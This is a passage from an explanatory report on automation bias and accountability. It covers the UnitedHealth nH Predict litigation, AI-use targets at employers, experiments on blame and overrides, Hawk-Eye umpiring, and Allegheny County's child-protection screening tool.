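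The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a widely repeated figure. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the figure to the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. The plaintiffs themselves estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to do so, so the reversals are weak evidence about the other denials. A reversed denial also doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong, since the algorithm estimates a length of stay, while coverage under Medicare's rules depends on whether a patient still needs skilled care. STAT found in 2023 that naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs in practice, so nobody outside the company can say how often case managers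 followed a wrong prediction.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims but let two contract claims go ahead. Those two claims depend on whether the insurer kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota addressed incentives in its *Order* of 9 March 2026. UnitedHealth had handed over appraisal and pay documents for some medical directors but resisted doing so for care coordinators, the staff who deal with patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled that the coordinators' records were "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce documents on their appraisals, pay and discipline going back to November 2017, before it used nH Predict. Comparing the two periods could show whether the company began to penalise disagreement after it introduced the algorithm, which interviews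 with a handful of former employees can't show.

Elkins refused a broader demand for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth staff. She also left open whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage, because the parties can argue that later. She ordered the company to produce documents but did not find that it had done anything wrong. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, again denied the central claim and said qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

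UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September 2026, denies the paragraphs about targets and discipline without further explanation. The paragraph about targets also alleges that the company set them to limit employees' discretion, so the company could deny the paragraph as a whole without claiming that it never had a target. The denial could therefore be consistent with the spokesperson's discussion of the 1% target with STAT in 2023, although the two seem to conflict.

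In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court postponed a deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence and invited both sides to propose other extensions.

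### Can an agreement target be justified?

Managers may have good reason to push staff towards a prediction like this one. For decades nursing homes made more money by keeping patients longer, and they sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need. Several former naviHealth employees found the algorithm helpful and objected only to how managers applied it. One supported using it to get patients home sooner, where most of them want to be and where they are less likely to catch an infection. If case managers tend to be too cautious, a target could correct that, much as Kentucky's legislature corrected judges it thought too harsh.

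That works only if the prediction is a good guide to the right decision. nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay from the stays of similar patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay also depends on whether patients have family to help them and can afford to pay. If earlier patients left because their money ran out, the algorithm will predict short stays for people like them, and those predictions may be accurate. By making the prediction a target, the company treated an estimate of when patients would leave as a recommendation about when they should leave.

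An agreement target also weakens the evidence that managers need to judge the system. If case managers stop asking for extra days and patients leave on the projected date, the gap between predicted and actual stays shrinks, and nH Predict appears more accurate. If the company later adds those stays to its database, the algorithm will learn from discharges that its own predictions helped cause. It is unknown whether this happened with naviHealth's data, but an employer that rewards agreement cannot treat the adherence rate as proof of accuracy. Houston's school district took a similar risk if, as its teachers alleged, it required principals to bring their classroom ratings into line with the software's scores.

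### Twice the output from the same people

Output targets are older than AI and much more common than agreement targets. They matter here because AI lets people produce drafts far faster than anyone can check them.

Software development is a good field to study because programmers keep detailed records. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reviews before they are merged, or accepted into the main code. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert, or undo, it.

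He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers working under a "2x" mandate to double their output. The developers' pull requests rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The share that reviewers merged and the share that the team later reverted both stayed flat.

The merge and revert rates stayed flat, which looks very good for the employer and is evidence against a collapse in quality. The merge rate should have risen if reviewers had started approving everything, and the revert rate should also have risen if they had let in a lot of broken code.

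They are weaker evidence about how carefully anyone reviewed the code. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's developers used to submit 1,000 pull requests a month and its reviewers spent 500 hours on them, or 30 minutes each. At 2.09 times the volume, the same 500 hours would allow about 14 minutes each. To keep spending 30 minutes on each request, reviewers would need another 545 hours a month. Unless the company has hired more reviewers, the existing ones would have to take those hours from other work, and a reviewer with a "2x" target of her own loses time for writing code whenever she reads a colleague's work closely.

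Merge rates could stay flat even if a reviewer began to skim. If she used to reject one request in ten for good reasons, she might now reject one in ten on a quick impression. She might also let more weak changes through while the AI's work was improving, and the two effects would hide each other.

Reverts have the same weakness as the error log in the earlier example, because developers only undo faults that somebody notices. Suppose 5% of merged changes used to contain a serious fault, and developers noticed and reverted 40% of these, giving a revert rate of 2%. If the share with faults doubles to 10% but busier developers notice and revert only 20% of them, the revert rate is still 2%. Developers may also fix a fault with a further change instead of undoing the original, and that fix counts as an extra pull request.

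When volume grows, a flat revert rate also hides a rise in the number of failures. If reviewers merge 900 of 1,000 requests and the team reverts 2% of those, it has 18 failures. At 2.09 times the volume and the same rates, it has about 38. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the software does. A shopping site could probably accept the extra failures in exchange for twice as many improvements, while a hospital might care more about the number of failures than about the rate.

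The count is also easy to inflate. A developer who splits one change into two doubles her pull requests without doing more work. This would do little harm to review, since small changes are easier to check, but it would exaggerate the rise in output.

None of this is evidence that the 802 developers became careless. Their AI tools may have written better code, and automated tests can catch many faults without taking up a reviewer's time. Independent reviewers could test for carelessness more directly by re-examining a random sample of changes merged before and after the mandate.

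### Appraisals that count AI use

In 2025, several large employers began to consider AI use in appraisals. In a memo he published that April, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, called using AI a baseline expectation and said the e-commerce company would add questions about it to performance and peer reviews. Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced a similar policy later that month. Business Insider reported in June that Julia Liuson, a senior executive at Microsoft, had told managers to consider AI use when judging employees' performance. In November it reported that Meta would make "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for employees in 2026. Microsoft and Meta both develop AI, so they also have a commercial interest in showing that their staff rely on it.

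These policies don't all reward the same behaviour. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and linking regular use to promotion. Log-ins measure little besides use, so a consultant who reads an answer, finds it wrong and discards it still gets credit. "AI-driven impact" is closer to an output target, because someone who spends an afternoon finding out that the AI was wrong may have little impact to report.

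A target for AI use can slow staff down even if they check cases as carefully as before. Suppose a caseworker takes ten minutes to decide a case properly, so she can decide 48 in an eight-hour day. If her employer now requires her to read an AI draft first, which takes 30 seconds, and she still checks the file just as carefully, she can decide only 45, probably with the same accuracy. If the employer also demands 60 decisions a day because she now has AI, she has eight minutes for each. After reading the draft, she has seven and a half minutes for work that used to take ten, so unless the draft makes the file quicker to check, she has to read the file less carefully.

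Employers often introduce both at once. Lütke's memo also told teams to show why they couldn't do a job with AI before asking for more staff, and von Ahn said that Duolingo would grant new posts only to teams that couldn't automate more of their work. A team that can't hire has to absorb extra work, even though such a rule isn't a quota. The staffing rule is therefore more likely to cause skipped checks than a question about AI on an appraisal form.

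Targets for AI use can also discourage staff from reporting errors. An employee whose promotion depends on enthusiasm for a tool has a reason to keep quiet about its errors, even if she catches and corrects every one in her own work. A colleague who trusts the tool more may then never hear about the problem.

### The employers' case for early targets

Staff can't know whether a tool is useful until they have learned to use it, and busy people would rather not spend time learning. This gives employers a good answer to the complaint that staff should be free to ignore a tool they don't find useful.

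Suppose a new tool adds five minutes to each of an employee's first ten tasks and saves her two minutes on every task after that. She is 50 minutes behind after ten tasks and needs another 25 tasks to make up the time. Over 200 tasks she would save 330 minutes, but if she has a quota to meet this week, she might reasonably never start. A target that credits her for trying the tool can get her through the early tasks, when it slows her down. It also signals official approval, and the experiments that HealthDay described suggest that such approval makes supervisors less suspicious of staff who use AI.

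Early use can also improve checking. A caseworker who has seen a tool fail on self-employed people's files knows where to look next time, unlike one who has avoided it for a year. Under-reliance is a problem when a tool is good, and urging staff to keep an open mind may do very little to reduce it.

But the argument depends on the tool being worth learning. If it never saves the two minutes, the employee stays 50 minutes behind and the target makes her lose more time. The argument also supports a temporary target, because after 35 tasks she has made up the lost time and knows more than her manager about the tool's value in her job. An employer that wants the benefits of early use could count attempts equally whether the employee accepts or rejects the output, lower quotas while people learn, and drop the target after a few months.

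## Accountability and blame for wrong decisions

An employer can drop a target after a few months, but staff still have to answer for decisions that go wrong, and many organisations count on this to keep them careful. A caseworker who knows she may have to defend a refusal she signs ought to read the file first, but whether she does depends partly on what she expects to have to defend.

Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly, such as deciding a housing claim on the evidence in the file. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, such as a manager, an auditor or a tribunal. Liability means bearing a legal consequence, such as paying compensation. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out that people in an organisation can delegate responsibility but usually can't delegate accountability. The head of a housing office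 can assign a caseworker to review the software's refusals, but still has to explain to outsiders why the office sent out a wrong one.

A doctor can be accountable for a mistake without being legally liable for it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient who sues in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A doctor who orders the wrong test but harms nobody may have to explain the decision to the hospital, but is unlikely to be held liable in court.

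### Answering for accuracy, procedure or agreement

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused their simulated flight task and its fallible aid in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They told some of the students that they would afterwards have to justify one of four things: their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed or their tracking. The other students did not have to justify anything.

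Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors. Being held accountable for speed or tracking did not bring the same benefit, so a vague sense of being watched can't explain the result. The students who improved were those with a reason to check the gauges, which showed when the aid was wrong.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 undergraduates who did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable.

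In his master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability among people working with automation. He then ran his own study, in which 40 participants played a computer simulation and half expected to be interviewed afterwards. The two groups differed on three of eleven measures, all related to scores and sharing resources. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the measure meant to confirm that expecting an interview made people feel accountable.

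Professionals may also respond less than students to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error, and holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported the same link in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* for students as well as pilots. But conscientious people probably both feel more accountable and check more, so the link doesn't show that employers can make staff check carefully by telling them they are accountable. The experimenters' warning may also have added little for pilots, because their job had already taught them to expect questions after a mistake.

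Accountability for procedure means having to show that one made a decision properly. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. Justifying a judgement made people less confident in it but no more accurate. The experiments used general judgement tasks rather than reviews of a machine's advice. In such reviews, a procedure could do more good if it made people look at something they would otherwise skip. For example, a form that asks for the income on the latest payslip makes a caseworker open the payslip, whereas she can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this file" without opening the payslip and later use the tick as proof that she did her job.

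Under accountability for agreement, people have to explain a decision only when they depart from the software. This can arise without anyone intending it, because people try to work out what their audience wants to hear. In an older experiment that Wilkins describes, people who expected to justify their position to someone with a different view either thought about it in more complex ways or moved towards that person's view. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability helped most when people knew about it before deciding and didn't know what their audience thought.

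Office workers rarely have such an audience, since most can tell what their managers think of the software. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers preparing reports may likewise expect the people they answer to will value an algorithm's advice. At naviHealth, a supervisor who asked only about stays that ran over the projection, however sympathetically, would have been holding case managers accountable for agreeing with it. Nobody would have had to explain why a patient went home on the projected day when they should have stayed.

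### Whom jurors blame

Legal scholars used to worry that malpractice law would stop doctors from following AI. Courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with normal practice, so accepting an unusual recommendation from an AI seemed legally risky. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern on a sample of American adults chosen to resemble the general population, like a jury pool.

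Tobia and colleagues had each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher score implying less liability. Slightly more than 2,000 people finished, but about a third failed comprehension questions, which left 1,356.

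Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the court-appointed medical experts whose opinions often decide real cases in Germany. The table gives average ratings by the dose the patient received and whether the AI had recommended it.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
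|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, doctors lost 1.22 points for going against the AI's recommendation, whether they gave the standard dose or the unusual one. They lost 0.68 points for choosing the unusual dose in itself. Disagreeing with the AI therefore counted against doctors more than departing from normal medical practice, although the harm to the patient was the same.

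When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting it scored 1.90 points higher than rejecting it in 2020 and 0.71 points higher in 2023. When it recommended an unusual dose, either choice displeased the jury. Accepting was slightly safer in 2020 and made no significant difference in 2023. So a doctor gains little protection by rejecting an unusual recommendation and following normal practice.

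In these two American samples, the penalty for disagreeing with the AI shrank from 1.22 points to 0.42 for the same dose. German doctors clearly marked down a colleague who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice, but the gap for the standard dose was small enough that it could be due to chance. German adults showed the reverse pattern. The penalty runs in the same direction in every comparison, but its size varies, and a lawyer would be unwise to quote the 2020 figures as current.

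Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a different mistake, a radiologist missing an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. This is closer to ordinary decision support, since the radiologist's error is the same in both cases and only the AI's output changes. A radiologist who expects jurors to judge this way has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even when a careful look suggests that nothing is there.

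Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could matter a lot. Jurors hear experts argue, deliberate with one another and can't be dropped for misunderstanding the case, whereas Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants for not finishing the study or for failing attention checks. None of the four chemotherapy stories included a doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether the software makes doctors safer overall. Participants also judged the doctor after the harm had happened. As Tobia and colleagues acknowledge, a doctor who is very confident that the AI's advice will hurt the patient can lower the chance of a lawsuit by rejecting it, and that may matter more than looking better in court.

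The experiments measured only how others would judge doctors, but doctors also act on the liability they expect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the law as unsettled, with doctors at legal risk both for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice. Many doctors will have to guess at their liability until courts decide such cases. The review also repeats a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

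### Tennis umpires and the more embarrassing mistake

Researchers could measure accountability unusually well in professional tennis. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed the crowd where the ball had landed, according to a camera system called Hawk-Eye. Officials still made their own call first, without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. The case shows what people do when a machine may publicly correct them, though it isn't about automation bias, because the officials were not following an algorithm's advice.

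A wrong "in" call is simple to reverse, since the challenger usually wins the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire then has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start a second argument.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, reconstructed officials' original calls in 698 men's tennis matches, 109 of them played before players could challenge calls. Hawk-Eye already recorded ball positions at the earlier tournaments, so the researchers could judge accuracy the same way in both periods. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, officials wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time before review, and 8.6 percentage points more often after review was introduced. Wrong "out" calls on balls landing up to 20 millimetres inside the line fell by 4.1 percentage points.

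Fear of correction alone doesn't explain this very well. Players' challenges overturned 33.8% of wrong "in" calls near the line but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so an umpire who only wanted fewer reversals would have leaned towards "out". The umpires leaned towards "in", where a mistake was more likely to be exposed but less likely to cause a dispute. The unpleasantness of a correction may often matter as much as its likelihood.

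Officials also learned during matches. After a public reversal, they shifted their later close calls away from the mistake they had just made, and they shifted further if the mistake had been a wrong "out" call. Their calls changed more after reversals than after challenges that proved them right, which suggests that they were responding to the correction and not just to the scrutiny.

Learning could also explain some of the overall change. People tend to see fast balls near the line as out, and the replays may have taught umpires to allow for this. Tournaments also did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that they observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and too imprecise to rule out chance. They could not identify individual umpires, but an official who had helped introduce the system told them that nobody had instructed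 umpires to call more balls in.

Knowing that a machine would catch their mistakes did not make the officials careless. Within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate before any correction was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be chance. Accountability had a clearer effect on which mistakes they made than on how many. Similarly, in a benefits office where wrongful approvals lead to an audit and wrongful refusals lead only to a form letter, staff might work just as hard as before but refuse more people.

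### Blame without control, and nobody in charge

Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what often happens after an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the discussion afterwards concerned the pilots' errors, and less of it concerned the automation that had shaped their skills and then handed them control in an emergency. Britain's sub-postmasters, who had to make up shortfalls that Horizon had falsely reported, were in a similar position.

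Adensamer and colleagues describe a "responsibility vacuum" that arises when an organisation introduces decision support without settling who answers for what. Managers choose the system, developers build it, others maintain the data, and a caseworker signs the result, but nobody can tell a claimant who was responsible for the decision. The caseworker may not feel responsible either. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", weakening its user's sense that the decision is her own.

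Often nobody is responsible for preventing a mistake in the software's output, and a caseworker then gets all the blame for it. For example, if nobody has the job of updating the income figures that the software uses, an applicant may be wrongly refused. People then blame the caseworker, whose name is on the refusal letter.

The other apparent conflict is that users who take the blame may follow the software more often. Blame should make them trust it less only if agreeing and disagreeing carry the same risk. In the earlier model of overriding, a caseworker who faced 10 units of blame for either mistake, and had no form to fill in, overrode the software once she was more than 50% sure it was wrong. Suppose a scandal makes her the office's scapegoat. She now faces 20 units for wrongly following the software and 40 for wrongly overriding it, because people will consider the override presumptuous.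 Her threshold rises to 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, so she agrees with the software more often, even though she gets twice as much blame as before for agreeing when it is wrong.

Heavier blame can still make her more careful. When the file can settle the matter, checking it now lets her avoid 20 units instead of 10. But when the file leaves her only 60% sure that the software is wrong, she will now accept its output, though she would have overridden it before the scandal. Heavier blame may therefore make her check simple facts, such as a payslip, more carefully but defer more to the software on questions of judgement, which are often the reason for having a human there.

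A lack of accountability can also push her to follow the output, but for a different reason. If nobody is likely to ask about either mistake, and each would bring her, say, 1 unit of blame, even a slight inconvenience will decide what she does. An override form that bothers her as much as 2 units of blame is then enough to make her follow an output she knows is wrong.

Adensamer and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should never exceed their scope for decision-making, so an employee can't fairly answer for discrimination by a model she has no means of examining. Many organisations don't follow this principle. To help, the researchers built VERA, a questionnaire-based tool that records who performs each task, who bears the consequences of mistakes and who has the authority to change anything. It flags people who answer for something they can't alter. A housing office might find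 that caseworkers are blamed for wrong income figures that only the vendor can correct. The pandemic prevented the researchers from testing VERA in case studies as planned, so its practical value is unknown, though an office could get much of the benefit by discussing the same questions honestly.

### Reasons for overriding, but not for agreeing

Many systems require users to give a written reason for overriding a recommendation but not for accepting one. Managers have sensible grounds for this, since an override may come from whim or prejudice, and a good reason can reveal a fault in the software. The requirement can also be very light, as it was for Kentucky's bail judges.

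But a form that applies only to overrides routinely holds users accountable for agreeing with the output. The form takes time to fill in, and if giving reasons lowers confidence here as it did in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, a caseworker who has to write down why she disagrees may begin to doubt a correct override. She doesn't have to give reasons when she accepts the output. This is an inference from experiments on another kind of task, and research on override-only forms is hard to find.

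The paperwork also lets an auditor criticise a caseworker's reasoning later if she overrode the system, but not if she agreed with it, because the file then contains no reasoning. A good reason for an override may protect her. The doctors in the chemotherapy stories might have fared better if their notes had explained why they rejected the AI's dose. But a caseworker who agreed doesn't need that protection as long as "the system recommended it" is accepted as a justification.

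*Augmentation or erosion?* endorses advice that doctors should record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one, and that the reason should not simply be that the system produced it. This treats both choices alike, but it can take a lot of staff time. In the earlier example of an office with 600 cases a day, if staff override 5% of the drafts and each written reason takes two minutes, explaining the 30 overrides takes one hour a day. Explaining all 600 decisions takes 20 hours, which is all the staff time the office has left, and most of the explanations would soon be copied and pasted.

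The office could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whichever way the caseworker decided. This would take two hours a day and add the same twelve seconds per case, on average, whether she agreed or disagreed. Staff would have to know about the arrangement in advance but learn which cases were selected only after deciding them. Otherwise they would take more care over those cases. The office would lose the written reasons for nine in ten overrides, some of which might have revealed a fault worth fixing. An optional comment box could recover many of those reasons, provided nobody holds a blank one against the caseworker.

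## Evidence from child protection hotlines

The child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a form that staff completed only when they overrode its software's strongest recommendation. The county also let researchers analyse thousands of its decisions and sit beside the people making them, which organisations rarely allow. The decision records show how often staff departed from a score, and interviews help to explain why.

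### From phone call to investigation

A teacher, relative or neighbour phones the hotline because a child may be at risk. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The call and the report take 25 to 35 minutes on average. An unnecessary investigation can burden and stigmatise a family, and a child can die if the county fails to investigate when it should.

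In August 2016 Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a risk score from hundreds of items in public records, such as earlier reports to the hotline, criminal history and mental health treatment. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, used until November 2018. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Another predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. Both gave scores from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of past cases. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

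A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which was really a default. Screeners couldn't reject it, but a supervisor could, after recording a reason. The score alone was a prediction, and this rule turned the highest scores into recommendations. About 29% of children in the reports that staff were free to decide had scores this high. (State law already required the county to investigate alleged abuse, so the studies mostly concern suspected neglect.)

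Departing from the software's score was part of the staff's job, because they often knew things that the software couldn't take into account. Before 2018 it used nothing from the caller's story, and from then on only a broad category such as "neglect". *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the score seemed high because of a father's records, although the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Repeated reports also raise the score, so two parents who keep reporting each other during a custody dispute can push it up even when the child is in no danger.

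### When the screen displayed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software had been misreading some entries in families' records as zero. As a result, screeners saw wrong scores for some families, usually too low. They didn't know about the fault, but they could open the correct records themselves. Researchers could not ethically plant false scores in real child protection cases, so the accident allowed a rare test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores on the screen with corrected ones, using decisions up to December 2017.

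The tool changed which reports the county investigated. The share investigated stayed at about 45% after the launch, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it had capacity for. But the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% among families whose corrected score put them in the mandatory range, and fell among families with low and moderate scores.

Staff still often rejected the default. They did not investigate 34% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, or 43% of those that it marked only because of the fault. They rejected the mistaken flags a little more often, but still investigated most of those reports.

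That 57% is not an automation bias rate. Most of the scoring errors were small, so a family shown as an 18 might have had a correct score of 16 or 17, and the screener may have heard something on the phone that justified a visit. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell when the software had miscalculated but not whether a particular child was in danger.

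Staff dealt much better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose corrected score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Families who belonged in the mandatory range had about the same chance of being investigated whatever the screen showed, even when it understated their foster-care score by more than 12 points. These results show little sign of the omission errors that were common in the 1999 flight experiment.

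The caseworkers who visited the families didn't see the score, so their judgments provide a partial check on these decisions. Of the families they investigated in the 11–15 band, they accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff may not have noticed the errors in the scores. A screener who reads the family's records and decides for herself will tend to agree with the corrected score, because the software calculates it from the same records. Her own check is still evidence against automation bias. Reading the records may also explain why staff more easily corrected scores that were too low. They could see a long history that the software had missed, but when a score was too high, there was nothing specific to find.

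In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022; a different Cheng) found the same imbalance in data up to July 2018. They compared families with the same displayed score, adjusting for the details of each case. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but under 4 points less likely when it was too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger. A missed child is also more likely to be reported in the news than a needless investigation.

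Staff investigated high-risk families no less often when the fault removed their flag, which makes it harder to credit the mandatory flag with the rise from 58% to 71%. Those families may have had unusually alarming records, or the tool's arrival, which came with a three-hour training session, may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the flag's effect from either of these.

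### Monthly meetings about overrides

In July 2021, nearly five years after the launch, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Several had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which the county's analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff sensed that they had exceeded one in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most reports flagged for mandatory investigation went forward.

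Some staff responded by agreeing with the score against their own judgement. One described helping screeners with reports that had a high score but raised no safety concern, and explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Case managers at naviHealth reported similar compliance, but the hotline staff had no published target to meet and complied because they believed somebody was counting.

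The interviews show what staff believed about the meetings but don't establish why the county held them. An analytics team can have good reasons to study overrides, but if managers never explain the purpose of the count, staff are likely to guess that a high count is bad.

The override form added to the burden of disagreeing with the tool. The tool's designers wanted the written explanation to slow people down and make them reflect. Staff found it tedious and may sometimes have avoided it by accepting a score they doubted. Supervisors could also use the form to report possible errors, but they usually heard nothing back. Staff said that when the administration did reply, it tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped sending feedback. Staff also said that they discussed their doubts with colleagues less than before, and believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often.

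These staff partly resemble the caseworker in the earlier example who stopped opening payslips. They had stopped reporting errors, but there is no evidence that they had stopped looking for them. The researchers watched them search records, weigh up callers' motives and discuss surprising scores with colleagues at the next desk. The job itself may have kept them checking, because a screener has to question the caller and write a report whatever the score is, and so has done much of the checking before deciding whether to disagree. A benefits caseworker who receives a finished draft has to make a separate effort to check it.

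People may also underestimate how much a score affects them. One screener said the tool had never changed her recommendation. The researchers then watched her switch from rejecting a report to recommending an investigation after she saw a high score. "I have to recommend it," she said, although the score was below the mandatory range. A single case can't show how common this was, but it suggests that staff could feel bound by a score even when the formal rule left the decision to them.

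Supervisors who agreed with the tool also faced complaints from caseworkers, who have to investigate every report that supervisors send them. The caseworkers objected to cases that didn't seem to need a visit, and supervisors found this awkward because the caseworkers couldn't see the score that had prompted the decision. One supervisor rejected a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. A screener estimated that if staff always followed the tool, the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers. In the earlier model, such complaints raise *F*, the blame for wrongly following an output, and so make staff readier to override. Pressure from colleagues may partly explain why staff still overrode the tool despite pressure from above.

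Staff also did not defer out of admiration for the software. The county had deliberately told them little about how it worked, to keep them from manipulating the inputs to get the score they wanted. So they experimented, for example by running the score with and without a particular relative. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this made some staff distrust the tool, but supervisors and several screeners still found it helpful when they were unsure.

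The fault study covers the tool's first 17 months, while the interviews took place in 2021, so the early figures may overstate how freely staff disagreed later. Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates allow a rough comparison of earlier and later decisions. Between December 2016 and July 2018, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 1.2 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, after they adjusted for the fault and the details of the case. Between February and December 2019, the figure was about 1.9 points. Growing pressure could explain the increase, but so could better software, because staff would agree more often with a score that was right more often. The county had replaced the model in November 2018, and Cheng and Chouldechova say it fixed the fault in February 2019. (Cheng and colleagues treat the scores as correct from the end of 2017, more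 than a year earlier.)

### Why newer staff followed the score more closely

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the staff had coped well with the fault because they had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. If so, the county would get worse at catching mistakes as those people left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked there before and after the tool's launch, with 16 junior ones who had started afterwards. A third group of 49 temporary screeners handled about a quarter of the reports.

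Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners. Between two otherwise similar families with scores of 1 and 20, the chance of an investigation would differ by about 15 percentage points with a senior screener and 21 with a junior one. The gap between the two groups of screeners is statistically significant but modest.

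Senior staff may have relied less on the score than newer staff because they had more practice reading a family's records without one and more confidence in what they found. Newer staff might also feel less able to challenge management, though nobody measured this. Another possibility is that the two groups handled different work. The average scores of their cases were nearly the same, but supervisors said they sometimes gave complicated cases to experienced people, and a score based on past records may be a poorer guide to those. Experience alone doesn't explain the results for temporary staff, who followed the score about as closely as senior staff did. Perhaps closer reliance requires both regular use of the tool and no earlier practice without it, but the data can't confirm that.

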